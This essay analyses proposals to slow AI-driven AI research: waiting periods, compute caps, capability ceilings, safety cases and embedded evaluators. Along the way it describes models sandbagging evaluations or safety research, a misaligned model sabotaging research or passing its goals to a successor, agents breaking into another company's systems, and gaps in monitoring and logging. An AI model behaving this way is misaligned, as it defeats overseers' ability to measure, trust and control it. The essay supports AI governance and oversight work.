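annawang's design lets the lab keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If every filing stopped the training run, labs would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Their researchers would also keep finding better methods during the halt, so capabilities would jump once training resumed. But this is a large exemption. A model can write and grade its own reinforcement learning tasks, so a lab could use the new model to improve that same model throughout the wait.

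The word "significantly" in Amodei's proposal leaves another gap. If the rule covered only models at least 10 percent better than the one before, a lab that improved its model by 2 percent a week would never have to wait, yet after a year its model would be 2.8 times as good. annawang avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the fifth weekly improvement would trigger the rule. A lab that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

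### What a wait costs

Suppose a lab gets a new model every 90 days, and each one makes its research 10 percent faster than the previous model did. If the lab has to wait 14 days before using each new model, it spends about 16 percent of its time working 9 percent more slowly than it could. Overall it loses 1.4 percent of its research speed, which amounts to about five days of research a year. With a 90-day wait, it is always one model behind and loses the full 9 percent, or about a month of research a year.

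If w is the wait in days, T the number of days between models and g the gain from each model, then as long as w is no longer than T,

share of research speed lost = (w / T) × g / (1 + g)

The loss grows when models arrive faster, because the wait then takes up more of the time before the next model. It also grows when each model brings a larger gain. If the wait is longer than the interval between models, the lab falls several models behind and the losses multiply:

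| New model every | Gain per model | Speed lost with a 14-day wait | Speed lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 30 days | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 90 days | 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 30 days | 50% | 16% | 70% |

The top row is probably closest to today's conditions, since the estimate for the several releases from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 is 17 to 23 percent. The bottom row is closer to the runaway loop that people fear.

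AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, counts it as an advantage that the rule has the largest effect if progress is about to become very fast, which is also when the danger is greatest. People who doubt that RSI will amount to much can accept the rule, because if they are right, the labs will lose very little by waiting.

The table leaves out how delays accumulate from one round to the next. Slower research means the next model arrives later, and the lab then has to wait before using that model too.

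### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its AI Futures Model to estimate the total delay. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

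These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland calls that generous because Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the estimates are medians, and Lifland describes their uncertainty as high.

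Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model but measured the delay to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

In Lifland's results, the delay roughly doubles between the first milestone and the second. Gould and Bostock's delays to superintelligence are more than twice as long as the waits that cause them. This is probably because the same wait leaves researchers further behind when progress is faster. At twice the old pace, a 60-day-old model lags by what used to be four months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it lags by what used to be 20 months, which puts researchers who have to use it at a serious disadvantage.

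The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that their estimates are right, because both use the same model and its assumptions, such as the heavy weight on experiment compute. They are more useful for comparing one rule with another, since many of the model's errors would affect both rules' estimates.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

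The figure is small mainly because Anthropic can still run experiments and improve its existing models, so when pretraining starts in January it will use better methods than it would have used in November. The missing training also matters less over time. Suppose a lab's total training compute grows 3.75-fold a year and its effective compute elevenfold, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. If the lab stopped all training for six weeks and then returned to its old schedule, its total training compute after a year would be about 4 percent lower than without the pause, a loss of about a week of progress. After two years the loss would be about two days, because the later training runs would be much larger than the missed one.

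Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. One possible reason is that in the standard AI Futures Model, a new algorithm immediately raises the value of all of a lab's past training, whereas a real lab has to train a model with the algorithm before it benefits. If Anthropic's next advance needs a new base model, the advance will arrive about six weeks late.

Amodei's claim and Lifland's estimate can both be true. A company that releases a product six weeks late may fall behind its competitors, even if the field as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities on almost the same day. Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Slowing the field was not Anthropic's main aim. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according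 to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay is worthwhile if Anthropic fixes its security before it has a more capable model that someone could steal.

### Capping the compute

A waiting period leaves a lab all its chips and restricts only which model its researchers can use. Other proposals restrict different things, and labs could get round them in different ways:

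| Rule | What it restricts | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The age of the models used for research | Many small upgrades, continued training during the wait |
| Compute cap | The chips used for research | Work done elsewhere or labelled as safety |
| Capability ceiling | The ability of the models used for research | Deliberately low test scores, better tools around an old model |
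| Safety case | Models that a lab can't show to be safe | Weak arguments that auditors accept |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the compute a lab uses for AI research. The cap would cover experiments, generating and filtering data, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these. It would also cover safety work that made models noticeably more capable. In the paper's example, a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on such research and 19 percent on serving customers. A cap of 15 percent would shift most of the research compute to customers and safety.

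Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is several times the estimated effect of a 60-to-90-day wait, but the cap is also much harsher, since the example lab loses more than three quarters of its research compute. They think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

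A percentage cap allows more research compute as the lab buys more chips. If its supply grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock, the illustrative lab would be back to its old amount of research compute after about 15 months, though it would still have far less than without the cap. A fixed limit would prevent this growth. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests holding research to 10 percent of what a lab spends on compute at the end of 2026, or even to zero.

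In the longer web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) count outside compute and misclassified research among the leaks that worry them most. Both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, a lab could pay another company to generate training data on that company's chips. It could also train on its conversations with customers, so that compute used to serve customers also improves the next model. Under the AI Futures Project's August proposals, labs would agree to do neither.

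Useful research may also need less compute than a cap allows. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that caps would be enough on their own. But he found that the compute needed for innovations that used significant resources was doubling every year, so a fixed cap should become more restrictive over time.

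Whether a cap on research compute or a wait slows a lab more depends on whether good researchers can do without most experiments, which is disputed. If experiments are the bottleneck, a better model adds little, so waiting for it barely slows the lab, but losing chips does slow it. If good researchers can do without most experiments, a wait slows the lab much more. A cap on all research compute slows the lab in both cases, so it is the safer choice for anyone who wants a slowdown and doesn't know which side is right.

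*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), rates compute caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. It describes using both as ideal, since a cap slows progress at once and a lag has more effect in the long run. The post's main author thinks the difference is small enough that he would back whichever is politically easier. He was replying to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who would rather block a lab's internal use of new models than reallocate compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

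A more basic objection to caps is that cutting capability research may add little safety if a lab can take chips from customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving extra chips from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic assumption. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

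This suggests that safety research can gain a lot without a slowdown. But the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, an assumption that limits how much a slowdown can achieve. The result therefore does not show that a delay of several years would be pointless.

### A ceiling on the model

A capability ceiling bans using any model above a certain level for research. Westover suggests barring models made after January 2026. The AI Futures Project also considers a limit based on a score, such as a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

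Over time, a fixed ceiling becomes much stricter than a wait. If models improve by 2.2 points a month, Anthropic's recent pace, a 90-day wait keeps researchers between six and seven points behind the frontier. If they were instead barred from using models made after January 2026, they would be about 24 points behind by December, and the gap would keep growing. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could adopt a permanent ceiling only if it set the level fairly high.

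A ceiling based on test scores gives a lab a reason to train its model to underperform when evaluators measure its research ability, since a low score would let the lab keep using it. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. A ceiling based on dates is harder to manipulate. But neither kind of ceiling would stop a lab from making even an old model more useful by giving it better tools or running many more copies of it.

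### Permission by safety case

Under the remaining proposal, a lab has to make a safety case, which is an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, the lab has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Lifland notes that Amodei prefers a rule like this over compute caps. Amodei wants to block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.

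In August, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that the ideal form of regulation, though the hardest to carry out, would be a system of this kind, in which assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and the government sets a maximum. In one example, the group supposes that full-speed development would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each could then add about 1 percent of risk a month. The group admits that this limit is, in one sense, enormously high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

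Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on risk gives a lab a reason to make its models safer. For example, the lab could keep its models' reasoning readable, even if they performed somewhat worse, and the lower risk would allow it to continue. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it would have to withdraw that model, whereas a compute cap would let it keep using the model with fewer chips.

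By the end of November, Westover, writing for the same group, was arguing against relying on safety cases for now. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and labs would probably carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Blocking only dangerous models might also come too late, and it wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a lab's methods before the lab has built anything dangerous.

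These are good arguments against using safety cases alone. But a waiting period, though easy to state, ends on the fifteenth or ninetieth day whatever the tests have found. annawang allows for a wait that continues until the lab has met some condition. That would require a judgement about safety, but the minimum wait would still apply if the judgement was poor.

### Whether the wait is long enough

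Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two that he called so valuable in September. If the trend between their two results continued, a lab would have to wait about six months to delay superintelligence by a year. Westover proposes a wait of that length as a stopgap, and the AI Futures Project suggested nine months in August. Lifland doubts that even an extra year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

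A 14-day wait would barely slow progress under present conditions. It is easier to defend as time for testing. A misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals, so it makes sense to test the model before it does research or helps build its successor. Some problems appear only in very long tasks or when many agents work together, and two weeks may not be enough to find them, so annawang thinks the wait may need to grow as models improve.

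Lifland also values the experiment as practice for longer waits. Each wait would also let Anthropic compare how much its researchers got done in the weeks before and after they gained access to the new model. Repeating this over several models would give a better estimate of the gain from each one, which determines how much research progress Anthropic would lose by waiting longer.

### Whether it hands the lead to rivals

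A lab that waits alone falls behind labs that don't. A 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about five days a year, which is too little to change how the labs rank. A 90-day wait would set it back about a month a year, and more if new models came out more often, so no lab is likely to wait that long unless its competitors do too.

Even if every American lab had to wait, rivals could benefit from the models those labs released. The AI Futures Project expects that with a long lag, the public would often get a model before its maker could use it for research, and welcomes this because society would have more time to respond. But competitors could then do research with the model while its maker was still waiting. The lag that elifland and romeo call "uniform" would also apply to outside users, and Amodei's wording seems to cover them too, but American law could do little to stop a Chinese developer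 who got access to the model from using it for research.

One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a full pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In August, the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay progress by an estimated five months at most, which is less than that year. A rule that delayed progress by a full year would give China enough time to catch up, unless China slowed down as well.

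Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this way of counting understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and the more of the research AI does, the more directly chips supply both the researchers and the experiments. He says the argument could fail if, for example, export controls broke down, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

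Parrack's argument supports a waiting period better than a compute cap, because labs can keep using their chips for research while they wait. Suppose four equal American labs shared the nine-to-one compute advantage, and China put all its compute into a single project that spent 64 percent of it on research. If each American lab could spend only 15 percent of its compute on research, it would have about half as much research compute as the Chinese project. Under a waiting period, each lab could have more than twice as much as the Chinese project.

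A lab that races ahead could still lose its lead to theft. The AI Futures Project says American labs are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so China could steal a new model soon after a lab builds it. Labs that slowed down and used the time to improve their security might end up further ahead.

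## Defining the forbidden use and checking that a lab complies

Howard's rule and the waiting period both forbid a lab from using a certain model to improve later ones. A lab that wants to obey has to tell its staff which tasks are forbidden, and an inspector has to check whether they complied. Both are difficult because staff may use the same model on the same day to answer customers' complaints and to design its successor.

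### Six uses of a new model

Suppose a lab has just finished a model, and for 60 days Amodei's proposed rule stops everyone from using it to improve future frontier models. Here is how the rule would treat six jobs that staff might want to give it:

| Job for the new model | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the billing system | Allowed | It has no direct effect on the next model |
| Testing the new model for safety | Allowed | The wait exists partly for this |
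| Alignment research | Disputed | The results often make models more capable too |
| Generating training data | Disputed | Much of the data is a by-product of allowed work |
| Speeding up the training cluster | Forbidden | The same chips can then train a better model |
| Choosing the next architecture | Forbidden | It directly shapes the successor |

Even using the model to work on the billing system can speed up AI research, because the lab can move engineers freed from that work to its training team. Only a ban on all internal use would prevent this, so any narrower rule would still allow some indirect help.

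Much of the code that makes chips train a model faster also makes them serve customers faster, so speeding up the cluster may not be a clear violation. An engineer could truthfully say she wanted to cut the cost of serving customers, and the next training run would still benefit. Amodei himself counts speeding up arithmetic on chips among the ordinary things labs have long used models to do.

Training data raises a similar problem. If the new model writes worked solutions for its successor to learn from, the lab has broken the rule. But if the new model writes code for the billing system and the lab later trains on its whole codebase, the successor also learns from the new model's output, even though nobody intended to break the rule.

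A rule could judge such cases by people's intentions, by the work's results, or by whether the task is on a list. Intentions are hard to prove, and results may not appear until long after the wait. A list is easiest to check, and Anthropic has already written a short one for outsiders, in the June limits on Fable 5 that Willison quotes. Anthropic would find it awkward to restrict customers' work on training clusters and then call the same work routine when its own staff do it. However, a list omits tasks nobody thought of, and AI research changes quickly.

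The Institute for Security and Technology started a programme on RSI in August with an $875,000 grant and took up the problem in December. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because a model that can start training runs without approval is more worrying than the same model answering questions.

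But the line between routine development and true RSI doesn't match what a waiting period is meant to forbid. If a researcher asks the new model to compare three architectures and then picks one herself, most people would call that routine development, yet the waiting period forbids it. The 30 November *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute likewise uses RSI to mean full automation, with no human intervention needed. A ban on RSI in that sense would forbid nothing that labs are known to do today.

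There may also be no single step at which development stops being routine. In *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to come from gains in models, tools and agent coordination, with each gain building on the others.

Other proposals use several grades of restriction instead of a single line between allowed and forbidden use. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), proposes five. It would leave ordinary research help unrestricted, require isolation and logs for automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, and require outside testing for a system that proposes its own hypotheses. A system that does most of the research would need a special licence, and the essay would in principle ban unsupervised development of full RSI.

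*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) sorts actions by how hard they are to reverse. Routine work goes ahead at full speed, but people have to approve a written case before an AI changes the training process for the next model or the tests that will judge it. This is a good way to keep people in control of the important decisions, but it would do less to slow progress, because most of the speed-up so far seems to come from routine work.

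For a waiting period, a rule that lists restricted systems would probably be more practical than one that lists forbidden purposes. A lab could block the new model from changing the training code, the training data and the software that assigns chips to experiments. The model could still do billing work, but an engineer who wanted to speed up the cluster would have to use an older model. The rule would not stop researchers from asking the new model about architecture, because it needs no special access to give advice.

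### The safety exemption

A lab can't test a model without running it, so any waiting period needs some exemption for safety work. annawang would allow only safety testing, whereas Anthropic's 14-day experiment lets alignment researchers use the new model immediately. There is a good argument for the wider exemption, since slowing down is meant to let safety research catch up, and it will catch up sooner if its researchers have the best tools.

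But safety research often makes models more capable too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew largely out of alignment work and then helped make chatbots successful products. A lab that has run out of problems with known answers could likewise use the methods from Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors to train a better model.

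In the earlier example, a 90-day wait reduced a lab's research speed by about 9 percent. If a third of the useful research could continue with the new model under a safety label, the reduction would be about 6 percent. This could happen without dishonesty, since a researcher who makes a model better at following instructions may sincerely regard that as safety work.

Larsen and Dean's compute cap deals with this by counting safety work as capability research if it makes models noticeably more capable. That works for a yearly budget, but under a waiting period somebody has to decide whether the work counts before it starts. A lab could instead let safety researchers use the new model freely and keep their results out of the training code until the wait ends. This would also delay useful fixes, so the lab would need a way to get urgent ones approved.

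The exemption also assumes that models do safety research well, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some of it.

### What an inspector could check

Permission to use the model is the easiest thing to check. The lab can remove the new model from the research teams' accounts, and an inspector can compare the list of permitted users with the staff directory. This prevents most accidental violations. But the list doesn't show what permitted users do with the model, and an alignment researcher with access could easily debug a colleague's training code as a favour. The inspector also has to check the accounts that automated programs use, since agents at OpenAI now do more hours of work than people.

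Usage logs record what people and agents asked for. Ginns and colleagues propose a scheme in which the research model can act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records every action. A copy of the record stays outside the company, so neither the model nor the lab could secretly change it. A second model, from a different AI provider, would check all non-routine actions and a sample of the rest. Ginns and colleagues concede that the lab would have to be willing, or legally required, to let a competitor's model read its research. They tested the whole scheme against five hypothetical incidents, and it stopped three before they took effect.

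Nobody can read all the logs. If one session in a thousand broke the rule, an inspector who read 300 randomly chosen sessions would have only a 26 percent chance of finding a violation, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. AI can do most of the reading, but a request to make a program faster may look the same whether the program trains models or serves customers. Logs also cover only the systems that produce them. In March 2026, METR reported that an outside test had found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents.

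Records of computing are harder to fake, because chips are expensive and a lab already tracks which team uses them. They are the main evidence for a compute cap, and during a waiting period they can show how heavily each team ran the new model without anyone reading its conversations. They work best for detecting bulk use. If OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, a synthetic training set of a trillion tokens would be a tenth of a day's output, which would be hard to hide. A 50,000-token conversation in which the model picks the next architecture would be one part in 200 million of that output. Either use could matter a great deal to the next model, but the records would reveal only the training set. They also miss work on chips that belong to somebody else.

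Interviews can fill some of this gap, because a researcher can explain why the lab chose an architecture and where the idea came from. METR's interviews at Anthropic provided explanations that benchmark scores couldn't. But people may not remember which model made which suggestion, and an engineer who hands a job to an agent may not know what other models the agent used. Staff who broke the rule would also have a reason to keep quiet.

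Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate cheating. If managers told a team of fifty to ignore the waiting period, all fifty would have to stay silent to keep it secret. Whistleblowers are much less useful when nobody thinks of the work as a violation, as with the billing code that later becomes training data. They may also become less useful as labs automate more research, because fewer people will know what the agents are doing. An employee with shares in the company could also lose a lot of money by reporting a violation.

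An embedded evaluator can combine all these methods, for example by finding an odd spike in the computing records, reading that day's logs and asking the team about it. In Brinsa's example of what an insider can catch, METR had to read both versions of Anthropic's report to see that the company's private estimate of its own speed-up was less certain than its public statement.

### Models that never count as new

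All these checks need a start date for the wait. A lab that trains its model a little every day may never have a model that counts as new. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, but this works only if someone measures the difference often enough.

An inspector could do this by keeping the last approved version available and regularly giving it and the current version the same research task. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 did roughly this, using human participants. If people finished the task, say, 10 percent faster with the current version, a new wait would begin. The threshold would be arbitrary, as is the length of the wait.

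A compliance test has to cover the tools researchers actually use as well as the model's weights. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at an October conference that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A lab could therefore leave the approved weights unchanged and still end up with a much better research agent. Solaiman also said that assessing a complete agent remains expensive.

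Ginns and colleagues would require human approval whenever a lab creates a successor model or puts one into use. That works well for models developed in distinct generations. With continuous training, someone would first have to decide how much change makes a model a successor.

Inspections can also take too long to enforce a waiting period. METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated research judged the models that existed on 15 July, and fixing a date avoided the question of what counts as a new model. METR published the review 113 days later, on 5 November, when a 90-day wait that started on 15 July would already have ended. An inspector enforcing a waiting period would need to work from daily records and report violations within days.

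### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing terms for outside inspection. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

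The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic explains that evaluators also work with other companies, and that architectural details could do a lot of damage if leaked but usually matter little for assessing risk.

That is reasonable for a general safety review, but it seriously limits any check on whether a lab is complying with a ban on AI research. An evaluator who can't see the next architecture can hardly tell whether the new model helped to choose it. Anthropic says it can approve exceptions where the information is highly relevant, and checking compliance with the ban would be a good reason for one.

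The worry about leaks is plausible. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information either time. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Anthropic's contract also separates the six from everyone else at METR.

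Under the new terms, METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, but it makes the final decision about what belongs in them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had.

METR had accepted worse terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models posed little danger. Anthropic could veto publication or cut any part of the review. It cut nothing, even though the review attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards. For METR's study of acceleration in November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the best evidence. METR kept the right to disclose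 that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Redactions would do less harm to a check on compliance than to a judgment of whether Anthropic's progress has doubled, which readers can't make without the underlying numbers. If a lab used a model for forbidden research on the twentieth day of a 60-day wait, the evaluator could report that without revealing what the research was about. But readers would have to trust the evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, partly because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company.

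Cotra also thinks most talk about verification is premature, because labs' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. This objection is stronger against safety cases than against waiting periods, because evidence can disprove a claim such as "We did not use this model for capabilities research before 1 March", provided the lab has defined capabilities research. Amodei wrote in September that embedded evaluators should verify a lab's commitments, so Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a natural first commitment for them to check.

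OpenAI and Google have given METR more limited access. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a pilot in which they, Anthropic and Meta let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. Each company got a private report and could approve which of that evidence METR published. This is useful for a one-time assessment, but a lab could break a waiting period the day after the assessors left. According to 春夏冬, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's plan for resident evaluators by saying OpenAI would do the same.

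### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. Anthropic explains that a bank knows its own risks in more detail than any outsider, so the authorities station examiners at the largest banks to notice trouble before it threatens the public. A frontier lab also knows its own risks better than outsiders do, and its most capable models may be in use for months before anyone outside hears of them.

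Banks are easier to examine than AI labs, however, because loans and deposits are measured in dollars and accounting rules govern how to record them. No such rules exist for classifying an hour of a model's work as alignment research or capabilities research. Bank examiners also work for an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its influence comes mainly from its right to publish. American bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, which would work poorly for evaluators without legal powers.

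Even regulators with legal powers can find a problem and fail to get it fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. An evaluator who discovered a forbidden use on the third day of a wait would need to report it to someone with the authority to stop it.

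Funding is another difference. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, although it accepts free access to models from the companies it studies. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from governments or a fund with several contributors, but it says neither source exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

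## Who could impose a restriction

If an inspector catches a lab breaking a waiting period, someone still has to stop the lab. That could be the company's own leaders, a group of companies acting together, a government, or several governments. The company can act fastest, but it bears the whole disadvantage if no other company follows.

### What the labs have promised

A lab's leaders control its models, chips and staff accounts, so they could keep a new model out of AI research tomorrow without anyone's permission. Their promises are in safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count twelve companies with such a policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google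 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its version of September 2025, all have thresholds for AI research:

| Lab | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
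| Google DeepMind, lower level | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a safety case before wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind, higher level | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Security projects, logging, alignment tests and a risk report with outside review |

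Only OpenAI promises to halt, and its threshold is very high. New model generations would have to arrive five times as fast as before for several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from its model o1 to o3 is "sped up to just 4 weeks". A forum critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the halt. That is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. The critique also points out that OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. It suggests that OpenAI should halt once an independent body finds that agents succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months.

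The word "until" weakens the promise too, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. Its framework has the same rule for hacking, and people have already questioned how OpenAI applies it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had rated its newest model only High, but later announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its tests supported a Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public can use. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to new safeguards and only a short halt.

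Google DeepMind's lower level is closer to present conditions. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Demis Hassabis as head of the lab in August, called RSI a major factor in the lab's faster releases, which sounds a lot like that level.

### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year produces as much as two years would have before. It compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

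In July, Anthropic clarified that AI doesn't cross the threshold merely by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it level, AI would be doubling the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic RSI, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The company had already dropped a threshold that was easier to reach. Until February 2026, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, the February rewrite removed both that threshold and the obligation. It also removed the promise to pause if safety measures were not ready. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The old policy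 had always let the company change its commitments, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that the promise to pause was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

A company also has an incentive to overlook that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it means months of lost work. Williams and Freund accept this argument and think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. But they note that the world lost a credible signal of danger, which a pause by Anthropic would have provided. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies continuing would not get the same reaction.

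Within months, Anthropic said it had met the new threshold, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's share-offering document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic still said in this version that no current model had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though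 the company was unsure.

Cotra had reached the same conclusion on 6 November. Her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy was that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed", but she stressed that this was her own opinion, not METR's. METR had judged only that the mid-July models might plausibly have crossed it. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

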